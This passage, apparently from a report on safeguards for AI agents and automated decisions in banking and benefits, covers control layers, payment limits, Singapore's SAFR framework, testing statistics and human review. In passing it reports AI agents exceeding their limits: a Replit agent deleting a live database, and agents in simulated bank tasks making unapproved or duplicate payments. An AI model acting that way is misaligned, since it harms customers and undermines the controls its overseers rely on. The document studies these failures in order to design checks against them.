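The safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars, and that Waymo should have suspended service sooner. The timing supports him, since Waymo reported suspending service at 5:55 p.m., but the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m. because cars already stuck in traffic could not return to base. Some cars also blocked one another, and Stanford CIS points out that remote staff who handle each car separately may struggle to clear such a jam because one car may have to move before another can.

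Stopping and calling for help is a reasonable fallback for one self-driving car on a quiet street when its software fails to handle a situation. It becomes dangerous when hundreds of cars do it on the same roads, so engineers also have to test the fallback across the whole fleet at once. A water company would face a similar problem if a storm made 100 pumping stations switch to manual control when only six operators were on duty.

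Waymo has since given its cars more information about power cuts so that they need fewer confirmations. This shortens the queue by removing some human checks, which is sensible only if the cars handle dark junctions well without them. The company told the hearing in March 2026 that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide and had improved its staffing for major incidents, but would not say how many people it had added. Since July, California law has required operators of driverless cars to connect emergency workers to a person within 30 seconds. Waymo cars were involved in gridlock again during the Fourth of July celebrations, and ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor then asked the state for stricter standards during major events and emergencies.

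## Limits on payments and changes to records

The Simplex monitor keeps a water tank from overflowing without using any information about how the main controller works. A similar program can check an AI agent's proposed actions on a bank account or benefit record against fixed rules before they are carried out. Safety then depends less on the agent's judgement, which is unreliable here because an agent can describe its limits correctly and still exceed them.

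### Separating the proposal from the permission

In *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) divide a payment into three layers. In the first, an AI agent turns a customer's wishes into a payment request. The second, a control layer, checks the request against the customer's mandate, the bank's policies and the law. The third, a settlement system, moves the money exactly as authorised.

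Davidovic and Tourpe separate the layers because a language model picks each piece of its output from a range of likely ones, so the same request can lead to different actions. The control layer has to give the same answer every time, since a completed transfer is legally final. They add that people still choose the rules, and the control layer only applies them mechanically. It will therefore apply a bad rule consistently, as Robodebt did.

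The separation also fails if the agent can bypass the control layer. An agent that holds the customer's bank password can send money directly, so only the control layer should hold the credentials for making payments.

### Access to accounts and records

The simplest limit is to give an agent only the access its task requires, which security engineers call least privilege. An agent that pays four household bills needs to see one balance and four amounts due, but it doesn't need access to the savings account or permission to change the customer's address. An agent that drafts letters in a benefits office needs to read the file but not to change the award. If the Replit agent had lacked permission to delete the live database, its mistake would have produced only an error message.

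Banks traditionally check who is logging in. With AI agents, they must also check which action is allowed, in what circumstances and on whose authority, according to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, JPMorgan Chase's July 2026 response to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. OpenAI likewise advises companies to limit an agent to the task at hand and to add stronger controls as the possible impact grows.

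Read-only access is the strictest limit that still leaves an agent useful. The agent can look at the account and prepare a list of payments, but the customer has to send them. It cannot pay the rent twice, but it can still wrongly tell the customer that the rent has been paid, or leak what it has read.

### Limits on amount, rate and payee

A cap on each payment does little by itself. With a cap of £500, an agent whose £820 payment is blocked could send two payments of £410. The control layer therefore has to add up payments over time. If an agent may spend £1,000 a day and nobody notices a fault for three days, the most the customer can lose is:

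Daily limit × days until someone stops the agent = £1,000 × 3 = £3,000

If a bank runs agents for 10,000 customers, each with a limit of £1,000 a day, a faulty update could cause the agents to pay out £10 million a day without exceeding any customer's limit. The bank also needs a cap on total payments across all accounts.

Agencies can limit changes to records in the same way. If software normally suspends about 50 benefits a day, it could stop at 150 and alert a manager. This would limit the damage from a sudden fault, but it would not have prevented Robodebt. The government wanted 20,000 notices a week and would have set the limit to allow them.

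A list of approved payees blocks transfers to anyone else, but an agent can still send too much to someone on the list, such as a landlord. The list is also useless if the agent can add names to it. Adding a payee or changing a payee's account number should therefore require a stronger check than paying someone already on the list. A benefits office can similarly limit which fields its software may change, for example by letting it update a telephone number but not the bank account that receives the money.

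### Delays, second approvals and duplicates

Delaying an irreversible action leaves time to cancel it. A database can hide deleted records for 30 days before erasing them. A bank can hold the first payment to a new payee overnight, and an agency can send a letter ten days before it stops a benefit. The delay helps only if someone learns of the planned action and can easily cancel it. The notice does little for a claimant who gets the letter on the ninth day, or whose reply waits in a queue, as replies did in New Zealand.

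Dual approval requires two people, or a system and a person, to agree before an action takes effect. JPMorgan Chase lists it among the possible requirements for higher-risk actions. Its value depends on how carefully the people check each action. Two copies of the same model are a poor substitute because they tend to make the same mistakes.

Unique references stop a service from carrying out the same request twice, but they work best when the agent does not create them. An agent that retries a payment may create a new reference, and the bank will then treat the retry as a separate payment. The control layer can avoid this by building the reference from details on the bill, such as the landlord's name and the month. If a bill lacks such details, the control layer can hold any payment that repeats a recent payee and amount, but this will also hold the second payment when a customer buys the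 same train ticket twice in a day.

### Stopping safely

A stop switch should cut off the agent's access at the bank or database, because a faulty agent may not follow an instruction to stop. The switch also has to deal with payments already waiting to go out, and staff need authority to use it before they know what has gone wrong. Some limits can trigger the switch automatically, an arrangement engineers call a circuit breaker.

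JPMorgan Chase suggests that an agent that cannot continue safely should pause, return to a known safe state or hand the task to a person or another process. If the agent pays rent, for example, an ordinary standing order could take over. The bank also wants firms to assess whether agents avoid repeated retries when a service they depend on fails. It describes many of these practices as "nascent" and not yet in uniform use, so its list is better evidence of what a large bank thinks is necessary than of what banks do.

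As with San Francisco's robotaxis, the fallback needs testing at the scale of a real failure, when thousands of payments may be waiting at once.

### Singapore's SAFR framework

The most detailed public design for combining these controls is *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, wrote it with eight companies and published it on 3 July 2026. PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* lists the companies as Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorgan Chase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa.

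SAFR is a non-binding industry paper. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and does not predict future ones. But Charltons Quantum's *Singapore* advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about it, because MAS's earlier voluntary frameworks came to shape its supervision. MAS has told parliament that its broader AI risk guidelines, which it was still finalising in August, cover agents.

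The framework places a runtime check between each decision an agent makes and its execution. From the description in Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, the process runs as follows:

1. The agent submits its proposed action in a structured record, the "governance envelope", with its reason and the supporting evidence.
2. The system checks the agent's identity against a register of known agents before it evaluates anything else.
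3. The controls repository supplies the rules that apply. They can come from regulation, the firm's policies, the terms of the product or the user's own mandate.
4. The disposition engine tests the action against those rules. It can deny the action, escalate it to a person, execute it automatically, or execute it with observation, which means that the action goes ahead but the system flags it for review.
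5. The audit log records the decision. The firm can add entries but not change old ones without leaving a trace.

Suppose the customer with £1,400 and four bills uses an agent run by her bank. She and the bank have set these invented rules:

- The agent may pay only her landlord, electricity company, water company and card issuer.
- Rent payments of up to £850 go through automatically.
- Electricity and water payments go through automatically up to £120 and with observation up to £200.
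- Any larger payment, and any payment that would leave less than £300, goes to her for approval.
- The system denies a second payment for the same bill.

The agent pays the electricity bill and then the rent, but the bank's reply about the rent gets lost, so the agent tries to pay the rent again. It then pays £40 for water and tries to pay off the whole credit card balance.

| Proposed payment | Result of the checks | Outcome |
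|---|---|---|
| £95 for electricity | Approved payee, below £120, leaves £1,305 | Execute |
| £820 for rent, second attempt | Approved payee and amount, but the log already holds this month's rent | Deny |
| £380 to the card issuer | Approved payee, but would leave £65 | Escalate |

If the first rent payment has not yet reached the account, the balance still shows £1,305. A second payment would appear to leave £485, and every other rule would allow it. The duplicate rule blocks the second payment because it checks the system's own log of approved payments and does not wait for the bank's reply. The customer can now say how much to pay on the card, which the agent should have asked at the start. If the electricity bill had been £150, the system would have sent the payment and flagged it for review.

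The weak point is the evidence in the first step. If the agent misreads a £59 bill as £95 and enters £95 in the record, the engine has no other figure to check it against. A bank can reduce this risk by having the engine fetch the amount directly from the electricity company instead of relying on the agent's reading.

Rajah & Tann Asia reports that firms have applied SAFR to routine payments and treasury work, document review in wealth management, and drafting material for clients. Routine payments suit it best because a rule can check an amount or a payee far more easily than the soundness of a document review.

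### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Long before AI agents, the American broker Knight Capital had limits that could not stop a much simpler program. Knight handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. The program, an order router, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The account below follows *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets.

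The router contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A counter had kept the function from sending more orders once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight installed new software that reused the switch that had turned on Power Peg. A technician did not install it on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

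On 1 August, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending orders that customers had not asked for. The router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with unwanted purchases of about US$3.5 billion and unwanted sales of about US$3.15 billion, and lost more than US$460 million on them.

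Staff had a chance to prevent this, because Knight's system sent 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error before the market opened. However, Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages. Once trading began, the technicians looked for the cause while the router stayed connected. In one attempted repair, they used a common fallback and returned to the previous version, removing the new software from the seven working servers. This made the fault worse, because those servers then started Power Peg too.

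Limits of different kinds would have had very different effects:

| Limit | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Maximum size of each order | None, because the trades averaged about 100 shares |
| Knight's existing price limit | None, because it did not apply to these orders |
| Comparison of orders leaving the router with orders entering it | Would have stopped it soon after it filled the first orders |
| Automatic stop at a total position of US$100 million | Would have stopped it after about 40 seconds |
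| Staff disconnecting the router after five minutes | Would have cut the loss to about US$50 million |

The last two rows assume that trades and losses built up evenly. At that pace, the router added about US$148 million of unwanted positions a minute. Knight lost roughly 7% of the value of its positions, so stopping the router at US$100 million of positions would have limited the loss to about US$7 million.

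Knight had a US$2 million limit on the account that collected the stray trades, but had not connected it to the router. The trades would have exceeded this limit in about a second. Knight's monitoring screen relied on people to notice a problem, did not show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The SEC also found that Knight had no procedures for how staff should respond to such an incident.

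A federal rule already required brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset limits. SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay US$12 million in the agency's first enforcement action under the rule. Knight had already lost nearly US$7.5 million in October 2011, when it mistakenly used test data in live trading. It fixed that system but did not check whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

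### American banks and outside agents

In 2026, some American banks found customers' own AI agents in their accounts. The banks could not put a runtime check inside someone else's software, so they limited access instead. *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on 13 October that unrestricted access by outside agents would put both clients and the bank at risk. Within a week, Citigroup, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab had also said that outside agents could not move customers' money, according to PYMNTS. Schwab was blocking Meta's agent, Muse, dozens of times a week.

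Banks restrict outside AI agents in different ways. Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Citigroup does not let these agents log in or carry out transactions, but customers can give certain data-sharing services read-only access. Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account and is limiting access while it works out who is liable for payments that AI authorises. According to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026), JPMorgan Chase blocks some services that use customers' shared passwords. Morgan Stanley has begun blocking outside agents from its platforms. Mills reports that most banks have authorised read-only access or are moving towards it.

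To set up read-only access, the customer approves a connection at the bank, which gives the outside service a key that can fetch balances but cannot make payments. The bank can cancel this key without locking the customer out. If the customer shares a password instead, the agent can do everything the customer can. Read-only access works only if agents use the approved connection, and Mills reports that banks have difficulty telling an agent with a password from a person.

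The banks also have a commercial reason for caution. According to Albu, American lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest. This would benefit many customers but deprive banks of cheap funding. JPMorgan Chase is building its own tool for moving spare cash, PYMNTS reports. Mistaken payments are a real risk, but a ban on all outside payments also protects the banks from competition. Requiring customers to approve each payment, as Bank of America proposes, would deal with much of the risk and still let them move their savings.

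### What limits miss and what they block

Many wrong actions fall well within an agent's limits, so the limits don't prevent them. If an agent overpays 10,000 customers' water bills by £12 each, no single payment looks unusual, but together the customers are short by £120,000. Bain & Company warns that even a correctly identified agent can take catastrophic action within its legitimate permissions.

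In the simulated bank tasks, a runtime check that required each payment to match an approval exactly would have blocked all 41 payments that agents made without approval or for the wrong amount. It would not have caught the required actions that agents left undone, because it checks only proposed actions. To catch a missed rent payment, for example, the bank would have to compare the bills due each month with the payments made by the end of it.

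A decision can also be correctly formed but wrong in substance. A Robodebt notice for A$4,950 named a real person, a real tax record and a plausible sum. It would have passed a check on amounts and a check that the software had applied the rule as written. Only a check on the evidence, such as requiring fortnightly payslips before raising a debt, would have stopped it.

Tighter limits catch more errors but block more legitimate payments. If the customer's rent rises from £820 to £860, the agent must ask her to approve the next payment, and the rent will be late if she misses the message. If her boiler fails, the agent cannot pay a plumber who is not on the list of approved payees. The harm to benefit claimants can be more serious. A three-day delay on changes to bank details protects most claimants from thieves, but it can leave a woman who has fled a violent partner without money while her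 benefit still goes to their joint account. Staff need to be able to grant exceptions to such rules the same day.

Escalation also takes staff time. If a bank's agents propose 20,000 payments a day and the rules send 2% of them to staff, that makes 400 cases a day, too many for one reviewer to check carefully. Raising the limits shortens the queue but lets more errors through. Sending routine questions to customers spreads the work, but people who get many of these messages may start to approve them without reading them.

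Stopping a system can harm people who depend on its payments. Suppose an agency pays 100,000 people £100 a week, and a fault gives 3% of them £40 too much. The fault costs £120,000 a week. Switching off the payments would save that sum but withhold the £10 million people are owed, including the money for 97,000 people who would have received the right amount. A better fallback is to repeat each person's last correct payment while staff fix the fault. New claimants have no earlier payment to repeat, so the agency also needs staff who can make emergency payments by hand.

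When software can take money away from people, the safe choice is to pause those actions and keep paying. When Australia paused automatic cancellations of job seekers' payments in 2024, people kept their income while officials examined the law. A benefits agency therefore needs separate switches so that it can stop cancellations, suspensions and new debts at once without stopping anyone's payments.

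## Testing before launch and in service

Limits cap the damage from an error, but agencies and banks have to test a system to learn how often errors will happen. No single test finds every kind of fault, so a careful organisation works through five stages, each closer to real use than the one before.

| Stage | Faults it can find | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Worked cases checked against the law | Rules that misstate the law | Bad data, and situations nobody wrote a case for |
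| Past cases | Crashes, odd records, far more refusals or debts than expected | Mistakes in the old decisions, and changes since then |
| A run beside staff, without effect | Errors in current cases where staff decided differently | Errors that staff also make, and people's reactions to decisions |
| Launch to a small group | Confusing letters, unexpected workload | Rare errors, and overload at full scale |
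| Monitoring in service | Drift, and faults that follow a change | Errors that nobody samples or reports |

### From worked cases to a small launch

A worked case describes an invented person and gives the correct result, which someone works out from the law without looking at the program. Guidance for American banks has long called for people other than a model's developers to check it, and the same separation helps when testing these systems. Robodebt's software matched its specification, so only an answer worked out independently of that specification could expose the fault. A single worked case, such as that of the woman who earned A$20,000 in ten fortnights and then claimed benefit, would have exposed it.

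Testers can't cover every combination of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no facts about a claimant can combine in 1,024 ways. Six well-chosen cases can include every combination of any two of those facts, but they may miss an error that occurs only when three facts combine. The Universal Credit fault occurred only when a claimant was paid monthly, payday was at the start of the assessment period, and that date fell on a weekend. The expected result in a test case can also match the law and still be wrong. New Zealand's software would have passed a test on winter heating payments, because the Act required the suspensions. Whoever writes the cases should also ask whether lawmakers wanted each result.

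Past cases include untidy records that invented ones leave out, such as missing dates or two people with the same name. Centrelink could have run averaging on mismatches its staff had already investigated and compared the resulting debts with their findings. But this kind of test treats old decisions as correct. If staff wrongly refused one claim in 20, a program that copied them exactly would get a perfect score. A system that does well on old cases may also do worse on new ones, as Amsterdam found in its pilot.

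Software running beside staff decides the same current cases, but its decisions have no effect. Staff shouldn't see its answers, because they may copy them. Suppose the two agree on 9,600 of 10,000 claims. Experts re-examine the other 400 without knowing which answer came from the software. They find the software right in 250, staff right in 110 and both wrong in 40. The software therefore made 150 errors in these 400 claims and staff made 290. Both made the same errors, if any, in the agreed claims, so the software made 140 fewer errors overall. But if 3% of the agreed decisions were wrong, each would have made another 288 errors. Experts would have to check some of the agreed claims to discover this.

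This stage is harder to arrange for an AI agent, because each step depends on the result of the one before. An agent that pays bills has to send a payment to find out how the bank responds. Testers can connect it to a simulated bank, but the simulation will lose a reply or delay a payment only if somebody has programmed it to.

Only a real launch shows how people respond. New Zealand's benefits ministry greatly underestimated how many people under review would report a change of circumstances. A trial with 1% of them would have revealed this while the backlog was still small enough to clear. An agency should choose the trial group at random, since volunteers are likely to be more comfortable with online forms. It should also wait for slow effects, since a weekend payday might not cause trouble for months and an appeal can take even longer. Even then, a trial with ten cars would not have predicted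 San Francisco's queue of stalled robotaxis, which formed because hundreds of cars needed help at once.

### What a test without errors proves

Suppose a payment system makes no errors in 3,000 test cases. Let p be its true error rate. If the cases are independent, the chance of a test without errors is (1 − p)^3,000. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that the result leaves reasonably open:

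(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 3,000 = 0.1%

Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound. For any large test without errors, it is close to three divided by the number of cases.

| Test cases, all correct | 95% upper bound | Errors this allows in a million payments |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A system that handles all 3,000 test cases correctly may make no errors in service, but the test can't rule out an error rate of 0.1%, or 1,000 errors in a million payments. A single error in the test would raise this upper bound to about 0.16%.

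The calculation works only if testers draw their cases at random from those the system will handle. Suppose people with two jobs receive 2% of payments, the testers left them out, and the system gets half of their payments wrong. It will make 10,000 errors in a million payments, ten times the bound. More test cases of the same kind would not reveal this, because the system could get even three million of them right.

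The cases must also be independent. Twelve monthly payments to each of 250 people make 3,000 cases, but an error that depends on a person's circumstances may appear in all 12 of that person's payments. The test is then little more informative than one with 250 independent cases, and the bound is about 1.2%. Developers also need new cases for the final check, because if they fix every fault a test finds and run it again, a perfect score shows mainly that they fixed those faults.

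### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An AI agent can do a task correctly on Monday and get the same task wrong on Tuesday. One attempt per task therefore gives an incomplete picture, and researchers repeat each task k times. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of the k attempts succeeds. It suits a programmer who can try five versions of some code and keep the one that works. The measure pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed, which matters more to a customer whose agent pays her rent every month. Two agents with the same success rate on a single attempt can differ greatly on it:

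| Agent | One attempt | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always completes the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Has a 60% chance of completing any task | 60% | 99% | 8% |

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k together with a test of customer-service agents. A language model played the customer, and the agent had to follow a shop's or an airline's written rules while changing orders and bookings. The test had 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Software compared the final database with the single correct outcome and checked that the agent had told the customer the required facts. To estimate pass^k, the researchers ran each task n times, counted the successes c, and averaged this fraction over all tasks:

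(number of ways to choose k of the c successes) / (number of ways to choose k of the n attempts)

If an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts, for example, its estimated chance of succeeding twice in a row is 15/28, or 54%.

OpenAI's GPT-4o, then a leading model, succeeded on about 61% of single attempts at retail tasks and 35% at airline tasks. It succeeded on all eight of eight attempts for fewer than 25% of retail tasks. If every retail task had been equally hard, that figure would have been about 2%, so GPT-4o must have succeeded reliably on some tasks and failed often on others.

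The test had faults. Its software did not check whether an agent asked for confirmation before returning a customer's goods, so an agent could pass without asking. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers later found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers in the key. An agent may get the same score every time because it is graded against the same wrong answer. Rupawalla accordingly warns that repeatable grades are not necessarily correct.

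Models have improved greatly since 2024, but researchers have also made the tests harder. A later version of τ-bench adds a bank whose rules the agent has to look up. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) reproduces single-attempt scores for models that have since been replaced. GPT-5.2 scored 25.5% when it had to search for the rules and 32.7% when researchers gave it the right documents. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 24.7% to 39.7%. Both models still failed most tasks when given the right documents, so searching was only part of the problem. *Learning on the Job* (2026) argues that many organisations' agents face the same difficulty, because internal rules are not in a model's training data.

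Customer-service agents built by AI models also did worst at banking in *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), averaging 5.9% on banking tasks but between 48% and 73% on airline, retail and telecom tasks. The bank's documents contain 2,969 separate facts, and one task can draw on up to 580 of them, while the documents in each of the other three areas contain at most 155. Agents designed by experts passed 82.2% of tasks across all four areas, so the way people set up the model greatly affects the results. In Rupawalla's October test, the newest of these bank tests, agents using much more recent models met every requirement in 41% of attempts.

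Rabanser and colleagues measured reliability separately from average success. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They scored the consistency of outcomes on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate. Five successes or five failures in five attempts score 1, while three successes score only 0.04. An agent that always fails scores high because its users know what to expect. Consistent failure is also easier to catch before launch. An agent that fails a task one time in five has an 80% chance of passing a single test, but only a 17% chance of passing eight in a row.

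Over those two years, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on a test of general research tasks. Most models still performed well when tools failed or data arrived in a different format. Many did worse when the researchers merely reworded an instruction, as a customer might by writing "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". The latest models broke the airline's rules much less often, but wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation. The evidence for any one finding is limited because the researchers used only the 26 airline tasks without known errors. The finding on charges is more convincing because newer models made similar mistakes in Rupawalla's tests, where agents repeatedly charged a customer's fees twice.

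Small tests are better at showing inconsistency than at ranking models. *CFAgentBench* (2026) tested three publicly downloadable models five times on each of 40 construction-finance tasks. DeepSeek-V3.1's success rate on single attempts was 29 percentage points higher than the share of tasks it completed all five times. That gap comes from comparing one model with itself on the same tasks, while the differences between the three models could have been due to chance.

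Repeating the same tasks is no substitute for testing more situations. Sixty attempts at each of 50 tasks make 3,000 attempts but cover only 50 situations, so the bound of 0.1% does not apply.

### Comparing software with the staff it replaces

Whether an error rate is acceptable depends partly on how well people did the same work. In the American food benefits program, state and county caseworkers decide claims with the help of software. Each state re-examines a random sample of cases, and federal reviewers check part of that sample. In the 2024 fiscal year, the official payment error rate was 10.9% of the money paid, with 9.3% in overpayments and 1.7% in underpayments. State rates ranged from about 3% in South Dakota to about 25% in Alaska. A system with a 6% error rate would do better than the national average, but its rate would be about twice South Dakota's.

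These figures include mistakes by households that misreported their income and exclude people whom staff wrongly refused, whom the government counts separately, so they don't measure the caseworkers' own error rate. British statistics separate the causes. DWP overpaid about 3.3% of benefit spending in 2024–25: 2.2% because of fraud, 0.7% because of claimants' mistakes and 0.4% because of officials' mistakes. Software that takes over an official's calculation should have to beat the 0.4% rate rather than the much easier 3.3%.

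The same error rate can cause very different amounts of harm. Suppose an agency owes 100,000 people £400 each per month, a monthly total of £40 million.

| | People affected | Amount each is short | Total | Payment error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered small errors | 10,000 | £40 | £400,000 | 1% |
| One fault that stops payments | 1,000 | £400 | £400,000 | 1% |

The 1,000 people with nothing to live on are much worse off, and they may all need emergency help on the same day. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes a similar pattern in AI agents, whose failures are mostly harmless but occasionally catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave rule violations out of their overall reliability score, because many good results could hide one disaster. They also argue that an agent needs to be more reliable the more it does on its own. An agent that succeeds 90%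 of the time can be useful to someone who checks its work but may be unacceptable if it acts alone.

Manual work can also produce large, widespread errors. In 2021 the National Audit Office reported that the Department for Work and Pensions had underpaid an estimated 134,000 pensioners by more than £1 billion, in some cases since 1985. The rules were complex, the computer systems were old, and the process relied heavily on staff noticing when to review a pension. Software that recalculated every pension when a husband retired or died might have prevented many of these errors. A fair comparison between manual work and software has to include errors like these, which build up over years, as well as sudden software failures.

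### Monitoring in service

A system that passes every test can still drift later. Some AI models also change continuously rather than in fixed releases, according to the law firm TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*. TLT concludes that firms need to keep checking for drift and unusual results after launch.

The best single check is for experts to redo a random sample of finished decisions from the evidence. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a week, checks 200 of them and normally finds two errors, or 1%, until a fault raises the error rate to 3%. If the agency investigates whenever a sample contains six or more errors, it has a slightly better than even chance of noticing the fault each week. On average it will take nearly two weeks to notice, during which more than 500 people will receive a wrong decision. When there is no fault, the same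 rule will raise a false alarm about once in 60 weeks. A larger sample would shorten the delay but take more of the experts' time.

For a risk score, the sample has to include cases the model did not flag. Benefits agencies can do this fairly cheaply. If 5% of unflagged claims contain errors, 1,000 random checks will find about 50. Random checks work badly for rare fraud. The example bank's model misses 50 frauds a day among 97,560 unflagged payments, so checking 1,000 of them at random would probably find none. Banks learn about most missed frauds when customers report them.

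Complaints and reversals are easy to count but also easy to misread. Suppose an agency stops 10,000 benefits, 500 people challenge the decision and 250 of them win. If those reversals were right, at least 2.5% of the decisions were wrong, but the true share could be far higher because 9,500 people never challenged theirs. A sudden change in complaints or reversals is often more informative than their level. If reversals double in a month, staff should find out what changed, and somebody with the power to stop the system needs to hear about it quickly, rather than after 15 weeks as in New Zealand.

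An average can also hide a serious failure in a small group. If 1% of claimants have someone else managing their money, and the system gets 20% of their payments wrong, those errors add only 0.2 percentage points to the overall error rate. An ordinary sample of 200 would include only about two of these claimants, so the agency has to sample extra cases from small groups as well as break down its existing results by group.

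After any change to the model, the law or the data, the system should go back through the earlier stages. Rerunning a set of worked cases may take only minutes, but someone has to update the expected answers first. When Australia made its job-seeker penalty discretionary in 2022, automatic cancellation stopped being the right answer to a third failure in the penalty zone. A system that still cancelled automatically would have passed a test with the old answers. A change in the data can be less obvious, as when an employer's new payroll program reports dates in a different order. A bank that rents a model from a supplier should keep using the version it tested until it has tested the next one. The FCA has warned financial firms about "overreliance" on AI providers, as O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*.

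### The FCA's AI Live Testing

The FCA also helps firms move from trial to launch through AI Live Testing, a programme for those with a mature prototype they intend to launch soon. Towers (2026), who heads the FCA's advanced analytics and data science unit, writes in *AI Live Testing* that the FCA wants to get firms past "POC paralysis", in which firms run one proof of concept after another without producing a product.

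Firms work with the FCA and a technical partner, Advai, in three phases: discovery, validation of the firm's testing framework, and tests of the system itself. They examine the model together with its setting, risks, input and output controls, and any human role. It is right to test all of these together, because a model that is safe for drafting letters may be dangerous once it can move money.

FCA (2025) planned two groups of about five to ten firms each. The first started in October 2025 and included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. The second started in April 2026 and is testing payments by AI agents, money-laundering detection and customer identity checks, among other uses, according to Financial Reporter's *FCA chooses next cohort of firms for live AI testing*. Testing ends this year, and the FCA plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. Until then, there is no public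 evidence of how many faults the programme finds. The results may also make the industry look better than it is, since firms that volunteer a mature product for a regulator's inspection are probably better prepared than most.

On 19 October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026), drawn from its supervision of firms and from AI Live Testing. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026) lists three main subjects: the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to seek good outcomes for retail customers, including vulnerable ones; governance and accountability; and operational resilience, meaning a firm's ability to keep services running when something fails. The examples explain how existing rules apply to AI and do not create new rules.

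Wraight's *Data Quality for AI Governance* (2026) reports that the FCA found firms were adopting AI faster than they were learning to govern it, with weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers warned that the regulator had detected failings at more than 200 firms and might turn to enforcement. Lawyers who advise on compliance stand to gain from such warnings, and the number of firms does not show how serious the failings were or whether any customer lost money.

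## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Monitoring shows how often a system goes wrong, but usually only after its decisions have taken effect. Many agencies and banks therefore have a person check decisions beforehand. Such a review protects people only if the reviewer notices the wrong decisions, reverses them and leaves the right ones alone.

### What a reviewer needs

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) takes four conditions for effective review from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers must have the power to intervene, know enough to recognise an error, be in a fit state to work and want to do the job properly.

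An officer who checks proposals to stop benefits needs time to read the file and the skill to work out the correct award herself. She needs information that did not come from the system, because if the software has misread a wage and her screen shows only that figure, she will probably accept it. She also needs the authority to refuse a proposal and a manager who won't hold a refusal against her.

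Staff may hesitate to overrule a system even when they have the authority to do so. From 2014, Polish unemployment offices used a program that sorted jobseekers into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in 100. The digital rights group Panoptykon Foundation found that the reasons included lack of time and fear of trouble with supervisors. Software design can have a similar but milder effect. If approval takes one click and refusal takes a written explanation, a busy officer has a reason to approve.

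Lack of time is the easiest problem to measure. The fraud model in the earlier bank example produces 2,440 alerts a day. Twenty staff who each work seven hours without breaks have slightly under three and a half minutes per alert. They can look through recent payments in that time but can seldom reach the customer. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, the bank needs 88 staff to check every alert, and its 20 staff can check only 560 a day. Raising the threshold to cut the alerts to 748 would allow about 11 minutes for each, but the model would then miss another 100 frauds a day.

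In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, four groups of three people had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the system's known weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades. The workshops were about designing better screens, so they did not measure how many errors people caught.

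### Why attention and skill fade

Even reviewers with enough time tend to accept what a system suggests, a tendency called automation bias. In an experiment published in 2023, 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing ratings that they believed came from AI. The researchers had deliberately made some of those ratings wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were misled less often, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

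Rare errors are harder to notice than common ones. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in simulated luggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the bags contained one, and 30% when only one bag in 100 did. Newly trained American airport screeners later showed the same tendency. If benefits software were wrong in one case in 1,000, an officer who reads 120 files a day would see an error about every eight days, and she would learn to expect the next file to be correct.

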